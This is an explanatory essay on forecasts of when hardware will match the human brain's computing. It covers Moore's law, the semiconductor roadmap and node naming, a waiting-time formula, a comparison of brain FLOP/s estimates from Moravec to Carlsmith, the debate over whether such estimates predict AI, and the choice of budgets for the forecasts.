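# The price of brain-scale computing, and how well the semiconductor roadmap predicted chip progress to 22 nanometres and beyond

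## What was being forecast, and what do the terms mean?

Brain-scale computing is hardware that runs as fast as some stated estimate of the computation in a human brain. During the 2000s, several writers on artificial intelligence tried to predict when it would arrive. They needed three numbers: how much computing a brain does, how much computing a dollar buys, and how fast that amount grows. Ray Kurzweil made one well-known forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), traced his dates largely to an extrapolation from hardware, plus a guess at how much machine computation it would take to upend society.

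Someone making this forecast in about 2005 was asking, roughly, when a laboratory could buy a machine as fast as a brain if chips kept improving down to the 22 nm generation (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). That generation was due in 2016 on the chip industry's shared roadmap. We assume the laboratory has between $200,000 and $3,000,000 to spend on one machine.

The 22 nm generation did arrive. Intel had processors on sale under that name by April 2012, and manufacturers have moved through several more generations since. The live questions are what that generation actually delivered and how the price of computing has moved in the years after it. (A date for the hardware is not yet a date for the AI. As AI Impacts points out, human-level AI could come before hardware and software both match the brain, because a surplus in one may cover a shortfall in the other.)

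### Speed, and what a dollar buys

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a piece of silicon that holds a great many transistors and the wires that join them into circuits, some of which do arithmetic. The usual unit for the speed of that arithmetic is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with fractions.

Peak speed, the figure on a chip's data sheet, is calculated by multiplication. If a chip has 1,000 arithmetic units, each unit finishes two operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks a billion times a second, the peak is 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or two teraflops. Real programs reach only part of this because the units sometimes wait for data from memory and some steps can't start until earlier ones finish.

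Price-performance is speed divided by purchase price. If the two-teraflop chip costs $500, its price-performance is 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. This is also a peak figure, and it excludes the cost of the rest of the computer, the electricity and the building.

### What Moore claimed

Forecasters cited Moore's law for the rate of improvement. The original claim is narrower than its reputation and concerns the cost of components such as transistors and resistors. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one gets cheaper. But a more complex circuit is more likely to be faulty, and beyond some number of components, the rejects cost more than the added components save.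 The cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate number.

In 1965 that size was 50 components per circuit. It had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he had drawn a line through only five points, for the years 1959 to 1964.

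Moore did make one forecast about cost. He expected that by 1970 the chip size with the lowest cost per component would have about 1,000 components, each at a tenth of the 1965 cost. That is 20 times as many components as in 1965, so the chip a customer buys would cost twice as much even though each component was much cheaper.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, plotted the component counts of complex circuits by year of introduction, a slightly different measure from the cheapest size he had used before. Counts had doubled every year since 1959, growing by a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", meaning that designers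 had put components in area previously wasted on isolation and wiring. The newest memory chips were already packed almost as tightly as they could be, so Moore expected only another factor of four from such improvements.

Without it, he expected growth to slow by about 1980 from doubling every year to doubling roughly every two years. A 640-fold gain over sixteen years means doubling about every 21 months, so two years was a slightly cautious rounding. Moore's law usually refers to this two-year doubling. The engineer Carver Mead coined the name.

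Neither paper gives a rate of improvement for speed or a price for a computer. Moore did remark in 1965 that smaller structures can run faster at the same power per unit area, which engineers later worked out as a rule called Dennard scaling. To get from components per chip to FLOP/s per dollar, a forecaster has to assume that the price of a chip holds steady, that transistors keep getting faster or at least don't get slower, and that designers use the extra transistors for arithmetic. None of these assumptions is absurd, but each could fail even if the number of components per chip kept doubling.

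### The roadmap

Moore's law gave a pace for chip progress, and the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) put dates to it. The ITRS was a set of tables and commentary in which the chip industry projected its own needs 15 years ahead. Its purpose was to coordinate suppliers, because a new generation of chips needs new machines and materials from many separate companies at about the same time. The American industry association started a national version in 1992 and opened it to Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan in 1998. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition* (2005) involved 1,288 experts, about half of them from chipmakers.

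The roadmap set out what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, and by when. Its editors described it as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide for research. They coloured each number by how ready the technology was. Red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture it, and the editors warned that it "would be a serious mistake" to assume that a technology marked red was certain to come into use. They also conceded that the roadmap was partly self-fulfilling, because companies measured themselves against its tables, and that it was reasonable to use its targets in forecasts wherever a manufacturing solution or a workaround existed. The year given for a technology was when the first company had it in production, with a second company following within three months.

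The last ITRS was dated 2015. In May 2016 the work moved to the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, which expanded it to cover data centres, networks and quantum computing and renamed it the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition* (2020) presents the IRDS as a continuation of the ITRS, and IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* lists editions up to a 2025 update. But the computer scientist John Hennessy writes on a slide in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* (2026) that the industry's roadmap lasted 25 years and ended ten years ago because it had become "too hard". Perhaps both are right, and the roadmap continued to appear after the industry stopped using it to plan.

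### Half-pitch and node names

The ITRS measured a generation by its half-pitch. The pitch is the distance between the centres of two adjacent parallel wires on a chip, and the half-pitch is half of that.

```
 #########         #########         #########
     |<---- 36 nm ---->|          pitch
     |<-18nm->|                   half-pitch
```

If the lines and gaps are equally wide, as drawn here, the half-pitch is also the width of one line. The ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) defined a new generation, or "node", as a shrink to about 0.7 times the previous size. Because 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, the same circuit then takes up about half the area, and about twice as many transistors fit on the chip. Repeating this shrink gives the familiar sequence of 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm.

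Chipmakers also used the same sequence to name their manufacturing processes, but the names stopped matching the measurement. According to IEEE, the half-pitch and the length of the transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it on and off) were essentially equal through the 1970s, the 1980s and most of the 1990s, so one number described both. In the late 1990s manufacturers began shrinking the gate faster than the wires to increase speed. A few companies then named their processes after the average of the two lengths, and later some used the gate length alone. Eventually, the number in each new node's name was simply 70% of the previous one.

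The figures for a chip's node, gate and half-pitch could differ widely. *Shrinking Features*, a text from the Vienna University of Technology, gives them as 65 nm, 32 nm and 105 nm for Intel's 2005 microprocessors. JEITA, the Japanese industry association, matched companies' node names to the roadmap's years in its *ITRS 2005 Edition* (2006). Its first three pairs appear below with the roadmap's projected half-pitches for logic chips. The last row comes from the IRDS.

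| Year | Name used by companies | Half-pitch | Half-pitch ÷ name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | "65 nm" | 90 nm | 1.4 |
| 2007 | "45 nm" | 68 nm | 1.5 |
| 2009 | "32 nm" | 52 nm | 1.6 |
| 2020 | "5 nm" | 18 nm | 3.6 |

The ITRS stopped using the word "node" in its 2005 edition, partly because of this confusion and partly because memory and logic chips no longer shrank at the same pace. This matters when checking the old forecasts, because "22 nm" in the roadmap's tables is a distance between wires, while "22 nm" in Intel's catalogue is the name of a product whose wires are further apart than the name suggests.

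### The forecast as a formula

Let R be the speed required, in FLOP/s. Let p be price-performance today, in FLOP/s per dollar, let B be the budget in dollars, and let g be the yearly improvement in price-performance, so that g = 0.41 means 41% a year. Today the budget buys a machine of speed pB. After t years it buys pB(1 + g)ᵗ. Setting that equal to R and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(R / (pB)) / ln(1 + g)

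If pB already exceeds R, the answer is negative and the machine is already affordable.

Because the numerator is a logarithm, the forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in R, p and B. If the estimate of the brain's computing power is too low by a factor of ten, growth of 41% a year makes up the difference in 6.6 years, and a tenfold larger budget would remove that delay. The forecast is more sensitive to the growth rate, which is in the denominator and so scales the whole wait. The longer the wait, the more years a change in the growth rate adds or removes.

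### One name for several rates

The term "Moore's law" refers to different rates, even within a single document. The 2005 ITRS edition gives the doubling time as 24 months in its overview and as 1.5 to 2 years in its glossary, while its models for future chips use three years. The glossary also credits Moore with observing that processor performance doubles every 1.5 to 2 years, but that claim appears in neither his 1965 paper nor his 1975 paper.

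Writers on AI often assumed faster growth than a doubling every two years. In a passage from his book *Beyond AI* (2007) that appears in Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, J. Storrs Hall wrote computer speeds as powers of ten and put Moore's law at "2.5 per decade" for a fixed price, which is a 316-fold increase. Doubling every two years gives only a 32-fold increase, so the two versions differ by a factor of ten after ten years and a hundred after twenty. Foresight Institute's later post *Early retirement* uses a still faster rate, a thousandfold per decade, in which an AI that costs $1 million in 2020 costs $1,000 in 2030 and $1 in 2040, "at Moore's Law rates". Kurzweil's dates imply about the same rate. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* summarises them as $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020, which is about his figure for one brain, and a thousand brains' worth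 in 2030.

Hall's numbers give a toy example. He rated a top-end PC of 2007 at 10¹¹ operations per second (a looser unit than FLOP/s) and the brain at 10¹⁶. The example uses his brain estimate without assessing it. The gap R/(pB) is 10⁵ in every row, and only g changes.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Yearly rate g | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (the 2005 roadmap's chip models) | 10 times | 26% | 50 years | 2057 |
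| 2 years (Moore in 1975) | 32 times | 41% | 33 years | 2040 |
| 18 months (fast end of the roadmap's glossary) | 102 times | 59% | 25 years | 2032 |
| 14 months (Hall) | 316 times | 78% | 20 years | 2027 |
| 1 year (Moore in 1965) | 1,024 times | 100% | 17 years | 2024 |

Hall's forecast of the "late 2020s" corresponds to the fourth row. Someone who accepted his figures for the PC and the brain but assumed that price-performance improved at Moore's 1975 rate would have forecast 2040, with as much right to say they were applying Moore's law.

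In 2009 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that falls in the cost of computing had "abated" since 1990, and that closing the gap between home computers and the brain would take another 20 or 30 years, longer than he had said before. Grace (2015), who reports the change, knew of no evidence for the slowdown. Moravec put a home computer at 10¹⁰ instructions per second, and his later figure for the brain was 10¹⁴. Closing a gap of 10⁴ in 20 to 30 years takes a doubling every 18 to 27 months, so many people would have called even this slower pace Moore's law.

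People have also come to use the name "Moore's Law" for different quantities. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* applies it to transistor density and reports a doubling every 2.5 years over half a century, though the total increase it gives, more than thirty-million-fold, implies a doubling time closer to two years. Grace (2017) wrote of a "price performance Moore's Law", which tentatively looked slower than usual. These different uses may be why people disagree so flatly about whether the law still holds. The IEEE announced in 2020 that "Moore's Law continues unabated". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says that it is dead and, according to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, has kept saying so.

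The forecast date also depends on the starting price. Two years after his book, Hall added a note to the passage on the Foresight Institute page saying he had not accounted for graphics chips, which by 2009 offered a couple of teraflops for roughly $500. That is 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, the figure used in the earlier example. At that price, a $1,000 budget reduces the gap to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s from a factor of 100,000 to a factor of 2,500. The date moves from 2027 to about 2023 at Hall's rate, and from 2040 to about 2032 at Moore's 1975 rate. Some of that gain may be illusory, because two teraflops is a peak speed that only highly parallel programs can approach, and ordinary PC programs of the time would have gained little from it.

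## How much computing would match a human brain?

The forecasting formula depends on R, the computing speed that would match a brain. No instrument measures R, and published estimates run from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, although Moravec, Hall and Kurzweil all based their forecasts on figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶.

Part of the difficulty is defining "match". In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs with only one existing bridge to study. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, though a better design might use far fewer. If it is steel, it has no equivalent in bricks until someone specifies what the new bridge has to do. Carlsmith therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to do every cognitive task a brain can do,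 by any method. Copying the way a brain does those tasks is a bigger job, and some of the estimates below are for copies.

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a neuron's output fibre to junctions called synapses, where it slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. Enough of these increases make that neuron fire a spike too. The size of a synapse's effect on the voltage is called its weight, and weights change as the brain learns.

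### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec's method barely involves neurons. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. A million fibres leave the retina, and each one reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina seems to get through about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so doing the retina's job takes

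100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec put the brain at about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An instruction isn't quite the same as a floating-point operation, so *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) converted the figure from MIPS to FLOP/s. It used a rule fitted to real computers, in which millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89, and got 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

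The method is attractive because it rests on programs that worked, but its last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is weak. Moravec scaled by volume, but his own neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, have a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10¹² instead of 10¹⁴. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, made a similar calculation in 1989 and gave a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴. The rest of the brain may also work quite differently from the retina. Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight for that reason, and because nobody is sure how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher numbers.

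Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but a tenth or a three-hundredth might have sounded plausible too.

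The estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

### Counting synapses and spikes

In the passage on the Foresight Institute page, Hall instead counted the brain's parts. He assumed up to 10¹¹ neurons, each with up to 10⁴ connections and firing up to 10² times a second, which gives a product of 10¹⁷. Because all three numbers were maximums and the brain doesn't run at full capacity, he divided by ten to get 10¹⁶.

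Kurzweil also uses 10¹⁶, but he assumes 1,000 connections per neuron instead of 10,000, and about 200 operations per second at each connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶. Hall didn't think AI would need this much. His best guess was Moravec's level, which he set at 10¹³·⁵ by averaging the exponents of an earlier and a later figure. He also mentions Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who kept insisting that existing computers were powerful enough.

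The firing rate is the weakest part of Hall's calculation. Spikes use energy, and a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, which Carlsmith relies on, estimated how much. An average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Lennie's estimate for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was 0.16 per second. Neurons can fire 100 times a second in bursts, but their average rate must be far lower.

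Carlsmith redid the multiplication with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ arrivals of a spike at a synapse each second. How much arithmetic is one arrival worth? In the simplest model it is a single addition, because the spike adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the next neuron. Synapses seem to store only a few bits each, so 8-bit numbers would probably be precise enough. Passing signals along would then take 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. (Had Hall used one spike a second, his 10¹⁵ connections would have given 10¹⁵ operations with no need for a discount.)

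Carlsmith's full range extends to 10¹⁷, which is enough for 100 operations per arrival at the highest rate. Modelling a synapse may take more than one addition, because real synapses release their chemical signal only some of the time, and the current they cause rises and fades over milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 operations for that rise and fade, whereas two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise it easily or leave it out. The range also has to cover the operations that determine whether each neuron fires and those that change the weights during learning.

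Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are the judgements of a philosopher who talked to more than 30 experts, and he suspects that those he reached may have leaned towards low numbers.

Recent papers have mostly adopted figures of this kind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s directly from Carlsmith. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a central value of 10¹⁶, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and cautions that the resulting numbers of "brain-equivalents" should be trusted only to within a factor of ten. Neither paper adds a new measurement of the brain, so their agreement with the older estimates does little to confirm those estimates.

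### Copying the brain in detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. It concerns a more demanding goal, whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and running a copy of it on a computer. They described a series of levels of emulation, each with more biological detail than the last. For each level they estimated the number of things to track, the operations each one needs per time step, and the number of steps per second.

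A simulation at the level of a spiking neural network tracks 10¹⁵ connections and which neurons fire. At 10 operations per step for each connection and 1,000 steps a second, this requires 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The roadmap gives 10¹⁸ instead, and later writers have quoted that figure. Carlsmith noticed the mismatch.

A simulation at the electrophysiology level divides every neuron into about 10,000 short segments and calculates the electrical state of each. With 10¹⁵ segments, 10³ operations per segment at each step, and 10⁴ steps a second, it needs 10²² operations a second. A simulation at the metabolome level adds chemistry by tracking 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments. With 10³ operations per substance at each step and the same number of steps a second, it needs 10²⁵ operations a second.

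A much coarser model, of whole populations of neurons, needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, while a much finer one that follows every molecule needs 10⁴³. People at a workshop on brain emulation mostly expected the right level of detail to be somewhere from the spiking network to the metabolome, though people who attend such a workshop are probably well disposed to the idea.

Two simulations described in the roadmap allow a rough check of its estimates. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ simple neurons with 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 processors running at 3 GHz. One second of brain activity took 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles across all the processors. A cycle is roughly comparable to an operation, so this is within a factor of three of the roadmap's 10¹⁸. Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues used a more detailed electrical model on an IBM supercomputer, with 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses.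 At a peak speed of 11.5 teraflops, one simulated second took 5,942 seconds. Scaling up to 10¹⁵ synapses gives about 6 × 10²¹ operations, close to the roadmap's 10²², though the true count would be lower because programs don't reach peak speed. For the same number of synapses, the more detailed simulation needs over 10,000 times as many operations.

Much of that detail may be unnecessary. The detailed simulation used the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how a neuron's membrane produces a spike. They take about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich devised a simplified model that takes 13 and, by his own count, reproduces slightly more kinds of firing behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom thought shortcuts like this might work for emulation, provided that the network as a whole doesn't depend on the internal details the shortcut drops. (Their appendix also gives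 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a brain of Hodgkin–Huxley segments. That sum seems to treat the 1,200 operations as the cost of a second. With the cost per millisecond from their own table, it comes to 1.2 × 10²¹.)

Physics may limit how much computing the brain itself does. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Sandberg calculated in 2016 that this would allow no more than about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. A floating-point operation consists of many simpler ones, so the limit in FLOP/s should be lower. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive but doubts that matching the brain would take more computing than the limit allows. The metabolome figure is 500 times Sandberg's number. If the limit holds, most of the operations in a metabolome simulation would reproduce chemistry that the brain doesn't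 have to compute.

### Communication and memory

A computer has to move data as well as do arithmetic, and on large machines moving data often costs more. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) therefore rates the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This unit comes from a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links a machine follows each second as it searches a huge random network. In the brain the links are synapses, and a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain rates 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The fastest machine on the benchmark's list in late 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, just above the bottom of that range.

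The comparison is loose because points in the benchmark's network have about 32 links each, far fewer than the thousands a neuron has, and because the calculation ignores all communication inside a neuron. The comparison and Carlsmith's estimate both count spikes arriving at synapses, so they aren't very independent, although AI Impacts valued the comparison as a fairly independent complement to the estimates of computation.

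AI Impacts also converted the result to roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, using the ratio of the two measures in existing supercomputers. A supercomputer of the time that could pass messages as fast as a brain would have had about this much arithmetic capacity, though a brain-like program might leave much of it unused.

The machine also needs enough memory to hold the program. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and noticed that this gave the brain one megabyte per MIPS, about the same ratio as ordinary computers. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses about 10¹⁵ bytes. It cites a measurement of "4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", but Carlsmith reports the measurement as at least 4.7 bits, and 4.7 bits is about 26 states.

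An emulation needs more memory because it has to record where each connection goes. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed eight bytes per connection for a spiking network, including four for the wiring, for a total of 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes. Their electrophysiology level needs 10¹⁶ bytes and their metabolome level 10¹⁸. What a person consciously learns may need much less memory. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people take in about two bits a second while awake, or 1.5 × 10⁹ bits over a lifetime, which would fit in 200 megabytes.

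Izhikevich didn't have enough computer memory to store his model's 10¹⁵ synapses, so his program regenerated the wiring at every step. According to *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, memory capacity is still one of the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammal brains, even though large clusters of graphics chips have run simplified models approaching human scale.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

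Some of the spread in the estimates comes from their units. Moravec counted computer instructions, Hall and Kurzweil counted events at synapses, and Sandberg counted elementary irreversible steps for his upper limit. As *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out, brains don't do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s requires a conversion. One arriving spike could count as one operation or, by Sarpeshkar's estimate, at least 40.

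Biological detail makes a far bigger difference. Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures for a single human brain differ by 28 powers of ten, depending on whether the simulation follows populations of neurons or single molecules. Choosing between levels requires knowing which details affect what the brain can do, and neuroscientists don't yet know.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith could find no simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and the models of 2025 reproduce only specific behaviours. A shortage of FLOP/s can hardly explain this for so few neurons. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of an old microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate as they liked. The methods revealed interesting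 patterns but did not usefully explain how the chip processes information.

Even a successful simulation may not show how much computing a brain needs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a model of part of a rat's cortex with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses, whose spontaneous activity resembled that of living tissue. But such a model can produce similar activity with quite different settings, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the mechanisms are right.

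Some researchers start with a simple model and add detail only when given a reason, while others start with the full biology and remove a detail only when it is proven unnecessary. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger on balance. His estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, looks like the best single choice for a machine that does a brain's work by any method, because it assumes realistic firing rates and leaves out unnecessary biological detail. The higher figures are more relevant to copying a particular person's brain.

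Speeds in the table are in FLOP/s unless it gives another unit.

| Estimate | Method | Speed | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Scale up from programs that do the retina's work | 10¹⁴ instructions/s (about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) | 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Hall | Neurons × connections × firing rate, less a factor of ten | 10¹⁶ operations/s | – |
| Kurzweil | Neurons × connections × operations per connection | 10¹⁶ operations/s | – |
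| Carlsmith | Spikes arriving at synapses × operations per spike, plus firing and learning | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷; 10¹⁵ probably enough | – |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | Central value from the literature | 10¹⁶ (10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷) | 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | Emulate connections and spikes | 10¹⁸ as printed (the product is 10¹⁹) | 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes |
| Same, electrophysiology | Emulate electrical state along each neuron | 10²² | 10¹⁶ bytes |
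| Same, metabolome | Emulate cell chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ bytes |
| AI Impacts | Spikes crossing synapses, as communication | 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS | – |
| Sandberg's ceiling | 20 watts ÷ minimum energy per erased bit | 2 × 10²² irreversible operations/s | – |

### Would equal speed mean equal intelligence?

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that enough computing power would still need the right software, and Carlsmith includes that condition in his estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further in 2021, arguing in an imagined dialogue with forecasters from Moravec onwards that the brain's operation count has almost no bearing on when AI will arrive.

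He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. People see the mistake because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. Brains and AI programs presumably use computation in very different ways too, but the details are unknown, so comparing their computing power seems more reasonable than it is. On this view, the date AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes given that knowledge, and only the first of these is easy to graph.

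Yudkowsky also thought that the error was predictably an overestimate. A fast serial processor can imitate a thousand slow parallel ones, but the reverse isn't true in general, and neurons are slow and noisy. He was therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations than the brain uses, with the requirement falling as knowledge grows.

Defenders of Moravec replied that this understates the role of hardware. Computing has grown by many powers of ten while the number of researchers has grown by only a few, and in studies that try to separate their effects, hardware accounts for more of the progress. In one of their examples, a chess experiment, a modern program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while matching the winner on modern hardware would have cost over 1,000 times less.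 But software looks much more important if the target is 2015-level play, because old programs barely improve with more computing.

Sceptics argued that no realistic amount of computing would turn the chatbots of the 1960s into modern language models. Defenders answered that researchers look for methods that suit the machines they have, so better software tends to follow faster hardware. Moravec had made a similar case from robotics. A vision program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. Programs that learned to read unfamiliar typefaces from examples appeared only as computers passed 100 MIPS. Defenders added that Moravec had treated cheap brain-scale hardware as a precondition for the research, which would then take time.

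The argument also covered the 2020 "biological anchors" model by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's. The model uses figures for the brain to estimate the cost of creating an AI, and it allows for better software by assuming that the computing needed for a given result halves every two or three years. Yudkowsky objected that this implied only about a 50-fold gain between 2006 and 2021, and he didn't believe that anyone could have built the AI of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computing. Cotra's defenders replied that users can enter their own assumptions about software, and that a series of different methods can still produce a fairly smooth trend. Yudkowsky seems right that a smooth average is a poor guide to what an old method could do with more hardware, but the average may still be good enough for a forecast.

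Grace takes a position between the two camps. The brain might use easy ideas that researchers will find soon after they have the hardware, or it might contain secrets that no realistic amount of hardware can replace, but most possibilities lie in between. Human-level AI is therefore more likely to appear around the time brain-scale hardware arrives than at most other times, but it need not appear then. Grace calculated in 2015 that hardware at Moravec's level was already cheap to use. Human-level AI had not appeared, which counts against the idea that hardware alone is enough.

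### Running a program and training it

The estimates in the table are speeds for running a mind-like program that already exists. Somebody also has to create the program, which in machine learning means training it. During training, a computer runs the program on examples repeatedly and adjusts its settings. The computing needed for training is measured as a total number of operations, in FLOP, whereas the computing needed to run a program continuously is measured as a speed, in FLOP/s.

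Training a program can take far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program. It takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

Suppose a brain-scale program takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run and learns as efficiently as a person. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so thirty years of experience comes to about 10²⁴ operations. A machine just fast enough to run the program would need the full thirty years to train it, while a machine a thousand times faster would need about 12 days.

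It is generous to assume that a machine would learn as efficiently as a person. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 4.9 million games against itself in training. A person would have to play nearly 450 games a day for thirty years to match that. Cotra's model therefore estimates how many examples a brain-sized network would need and multiplies that number by the computation required to process each one.

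In 1998, Moravec expected this division of labour. He imagined large computers at a factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, doing the training once. The makers would then copy the result into any number of robots, so each would start work fully trained. A laboratory with a single brain-scale machine could likewise run a program that someone else had trained, long before it could afford to train one itself.

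## Why look at machines costing $200,000 to $3,000,000?

Predicting when computers will reach the brain's speed requires a budget as well as an estimate of that speed. Because chips can work in parallel, a buyer with ten times the money can assemble a machine roughly ten times as fast and reach brain scale years before everyone else. The budget is B in the forecasting formula, and forecasters have chosen values that differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

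### What a brain-scale machine may cost

In 1998 the largest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He expected later supercomputers to surpass the brain within about a decade, but he didn't expect humanlike robots until the 2020s, entirely because of the price. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real ones were available and physicists needed the machine for simulations that nothing cheaper could run. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he suggested about $1,000 for the computer.

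Grace (2015) thought $1,000 was far too low. A $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, and a human-level worker could earn several hundred times that. Grace expected somebody to build an AI when the hardware cost about $1 million, if not sooner, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces someone who earns $50 an hour should be worth about that much. Sandberg and Bostrom also used $1 million when they estimated dates for their levels of emulation.

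Grace's two calculations assume different working hours. A machine that earns $50 an hour day and night for three years brings in $1.3 million, but at 40 hours a week, which the 16-cent figure assumes, it brings in only $312,000. That is still about 300 times Moravec's figure, so the objection still holds. If the price of computing falls tenfold every four years, as Grace assumed, a budget a thousand times larger brings the date forward by 12 years. At Moore's 1975 rate, the date would move forward by 20 years.

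Moravec's $1,000 figure makes more sense for the robots he had in mind. As Foresight Institute's post on early retirement points out, a mobile robot has to carry its computer and run it on batteries, although a wireless link to a stationary machine would avoid this. The figure may also be a fair guess at the price at which such computers become common, but it looks much too strict as a condition for building the first one.

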